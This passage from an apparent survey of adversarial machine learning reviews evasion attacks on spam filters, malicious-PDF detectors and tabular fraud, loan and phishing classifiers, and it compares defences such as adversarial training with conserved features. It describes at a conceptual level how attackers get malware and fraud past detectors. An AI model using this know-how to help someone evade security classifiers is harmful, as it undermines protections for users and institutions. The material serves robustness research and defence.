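Constraints make the opponent's task harder, but a game can also overlook changes that are easy to make. In the cost formula of Lowd and Meek, replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, although a spammer loses almost nothing by it. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, put features that can stand in for each other into the same equivalence class. If x is the spammer's ideal email and x′ the altered one, the cost is

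the sum over all features i of the smallest aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the spammer and j runs over the features in i's class that the spammer has changed. When "cash" replaces "money", the new value for "cash" is 1, which matches the old value for "money", so that term is 0. The term for "cash" is 0 for the same reason. The swap is free, while deleting "money" without a replacement still costs a₁, if "money" is feature 1.

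Designers of spam filters usually keep only the most informative words, so that the filter doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. If the filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", the spammer can remove the evidence by writing "cash" instead, without changing the meaning of the message. If the filter keeps both words and gives them similar weights, the swap doesn't help the spammer.

Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. Each round had 3,172 emails for training and 2,000 for testing, half of them spam. A simulated spammer with a limited budget then altered the test spam, and in some runs could swap words that differed by up to two letters. Without the spammer, error was typically lowest at a certain number of features. With the spammer, that number tended to be higher, whichever cost formula applied. Larger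 groups of interchangeable words (equivalence classes) could make the increase in error more dramatic. Dekel and Shamir also recommended spreading weight over many features, but to protect against features that disappear.

A simple remedy is to merge each equivalence class into one feature, such as "contains 'money' or 'cash'". Merging often led to fewer errors than Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg method on the Enron emails, but did relatively badly on Ling-Spam. It loses information if, say, "cash" is much more common than "money" in legitimate mail.

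Li and Vorobeychik also solved a Stackelberg game in which the designer anticipates the spammer's substitutions and an L1 penalty discourages large weights. The penalty favours using few words, but the solution used more as the spammer was allowed more test messages. This method made fewer errors than the alternatives on both email collections and on a set of web advertisements. However, the test spammer behaved much as the designer's model assumed, and a real designer might not have that advantage.

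### Does feature-space training stop working attacks?

The spammers in these experiments were simulated by changing feature values. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training against such an opponent protects a classifier from attacks on real files. It studied four detectors of malicious PDF documents. SL2013 and Hidost use the structure of a file, while two versions of PDFRate use its content, such as keywords and details about the author. One version has numerical features and the other only yes-or-no features.

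They used adversarial training, in which an attack program and the detector take turns. Balcan and colleagues proved that this can go on for ever when the builder responds only to the latest attack. In this version, every altered example stays in the training set, so the detector also trains on all the earlier attacks. Yes-or-no features allow only finitely many examples, so the attack program must eventually run out of new ones. At that point the training set already contains the attack program's replies to the final detector, so the loss under those attacks can't exceed the loss on the training set. Li and Vorobeychik prove in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018) that when this process converges, it minimises an upper limit on the loss under attack.

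The feature-space opponent in Tong and colleagues' experiment chooses new values x for a malicious file with values x₀ to minimise

the detector's score for x + λ × the squared L2 distance between x and x₀,

where a lower score looks more harmless and λ sets the price of change. For comparison, they also trained detectors against EvadeML, an existing program that alters actual files and checks that they are still malicious. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of these files that it failed to get past each detector.

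| Detector | No special training | Feature-space training | Feature-space training with conserved features | Training on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Ordinary feature-space training was enough for the content-based detectors but left the structure-based ones fairly weak. That weakness was avoidable, because these detectors reached 96% and 98% when trained on EvadeML.

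### What conserved features add

A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. Tong and colleagues found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, seven among Hidost's 961 and four among the 135 in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. They then repeated the feature-space training without letting the opponent change these features.

Detectors trained with the rule resisted EvadeML much better, even though the rule gives the opponent fewer options in training. This is probably because an opponent who can clear any feature creates training examples that are labelled malicious but lack the parts a malicious file needs. The detector has to flag these examples by their other features, so it learns to rely less on the features a real attacker must keep. The rule also reduced the harm to ordinary performance, as detectors trained without it caught noticeably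 fewer malicious files when the designer allowed very few false alarms.

Standard statistical methods are poor at finding conserved features because they select features that distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, and a feature essential to an attack can also be common in harmless documents. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Fixing only the JavaScript-related features, as an expert might, raised SL2013's score to 100% but Hidost's to only 53%.

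A detector that used only SL2013's conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack. However, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. It is better to keep all the features in the detector and use the conserved ones to restrict the opponent in training.

Training on one real attack also gave only narrow protection. MalGAN, a different attack program, adds features to a malicious file's list of values without producing a file. Most detectors trained on EvadeML stopped none of MalGAN's attacks, while those trained in feature space with conserved features stopped all of them. Another attack hid the conserved features from PDFRate. A detector that used only those features stopped none of these attacks, but the one trained in feature space with those features held fixed stopped 98%.

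These results cover one file format and one training method, and each percentage is based on a small number of files. The evidence is still unusually direct because EvadeML and most of the other test attacks changed working files instead of lists of feature values.

### Attacks on tables

For loans, web addresses and network traffic, researchers usually approximate feasibility with written rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* builds on an earlier method, CPGD, which follows the classifier's gradient towards a mistake and subtracts a penalty for each broken rule. In the payment example, a total of $150 with goods at $180 and delivery at $20 could incur a penalty of 50. The newer method, CAPGD, also repairs the record after each step by recalculating the total as $200. It adapts its step size and makes a second attempt from a random starting point. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and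 then a slower search that doesn't need gradients.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. The datasets had from 28 features for loans to 24,222 for malware, and the botnet data had 360 constraints. One rule for web addresses is that a host name can't be longer than the whole address.

The next table combines results from the two studies for networks without special training. The score is the percentage of cases from the critical class, such as phishing addresses or loans to reject, that the network still labels correctly. LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, doesn't account for relations between features.

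| Data and network | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

All four networks look perfectly robust when judged by LowProFool alone, partly because of how attacks are scored. If an attack produces a record that breaks a rule, both studies count the attack as a failure and the original record as correctly classified. An attack that ignores the rules may therefore fool the network every time and still be counted as a failure. If the researchers had counted every record that fooled the network as a success, the same attack would have made the networks look less robust than they are. Simonetto and colleagues found that, without adversarial training,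 a network's score against attacks that ignore constraints was unrelated to its score against attacks that respect them.

Constraint-aware attacks can also miss a classifier's weaknesses. On the botnet data, CAPGD found no successful attacks against TabNet, but the slower search succeeded in every case. All the malware networks scored at least 93% against CAA, which may mean that they are robust or that the attack couldn't handle so many features.

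The scores can also make a classifier that flags almost everything look good, because they cover only the critical class. After adversarial training, TabNet scored 91.8% on phishing addresses under attack. But its accuracy on unaltered data had fallen to 70%, so it was labelling about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing.

### Tabular foundation models

A newer kind of model for tables learns from many synthetic tables. Given labelled examples and a new case, it classifies the case without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA against two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared the results with those for conventional models, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows scores before and after the attack.

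| Model | Loans | Phishing | Survival in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. Even these low scores may overstate their robustness. The table uses 100 rounds of search, and on the phishing data both models' scores fell by more than half when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. Doubling the permitted distance from 0.5 to 1.0 made little difference on loans or phishing, so something else seems to limit the attack at these distances, perhaps the constraints or the quality of the search.

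Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces some of the labelled examples with altered ones and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It raised one score on the loan data from 9.9% to 41.2%, still well below the 81.5% they report for an STG network trained against attacks.

None of these tests changed a real object. A record that satisfies every rule may still not correspond to any actual web address or loan, and may look strange to a person who checks it. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows that a standard norm-bounded attack on census records produces combinations of values that stand out from the real data. Programs that learn to generate typical records don't solve the problem by themselves. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites a report in which up to 99% of generated samples broke feasibility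 constraints.

### Is the feature-space game a safe over-estimate?

Someone can accept all this and still defend games in feature space on the grounds that impossible changes only make the opponent stronger. A classifier that withstands a player who can choose any values also withstands a fraudster who can choose only some of them. The same argument applies to distances. Under the same norm, the nearest adversarial example among all lists of values can't be farther away than the nearest feasible one, so a safe radius in feature space is also safe in reality.

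This reasoning is valid if the game's permitted set contains every feasible change, but a norm ball often leaves some out. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a large change in feature space by adding a lot of harmless content to a file, without affecting what the file does. A limit on the number of changed words can exclude an email that reads almost the same after many substitutions.

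Adding constraints can cause the same problem. In the payment example, the number of payments made that day returns to zero at midnight, so the earlier assumption that it could only rise was wrong. If the fraudster waits until then, the original order of $200 has 10 points and gets through in one payment. A game in which the count can only rise would wrongly show that the fraudster can't get all four items.

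Overestimating what an opponent can change can also make a safe classifier look vulnerable. If a classifier fails against a player who can choose half an item, we don't know whether any real payment would get past it. A bank that trained its classifier to stop half-item payments could lose accuracy without any benefit. Kireev and colleagues' training method has the same risk.

Training against a stronger hypothetical opponent doesn't guarantee better protection against a real one. Hidost stopped 70% of EvadeML's attacks after training against an opponent who could change any feature, and 100% after training against one who couldn't change seven of them. The argument about permitted sets still holds, but it applies only to classifiers that withstand every permitted change, and retraining didn't guarantee that Hidost would.

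Which changes are feasible also depends on the system around the classifier. A fraudster can't submit a total that disagrees with the prices if the bank calculates the total itself, but can easily submit the "impossible" value of $150 if the bank accepts totals without checking them. A designer can make attacks harder by checking relations between features, or by creating new relations. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) reports that deliberately adding constraints protected models as well as adversarial retraining did.

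A designer trying to prove that a classifier is safe should leave out any constraint that may not hold, because a false constraint can hide an attack. Leaving it out can, however, make the proof harder or impossible. For training, the experiments on PDF files suggest including the constraints that an attacker can't avoid, then testing the result on real objects.
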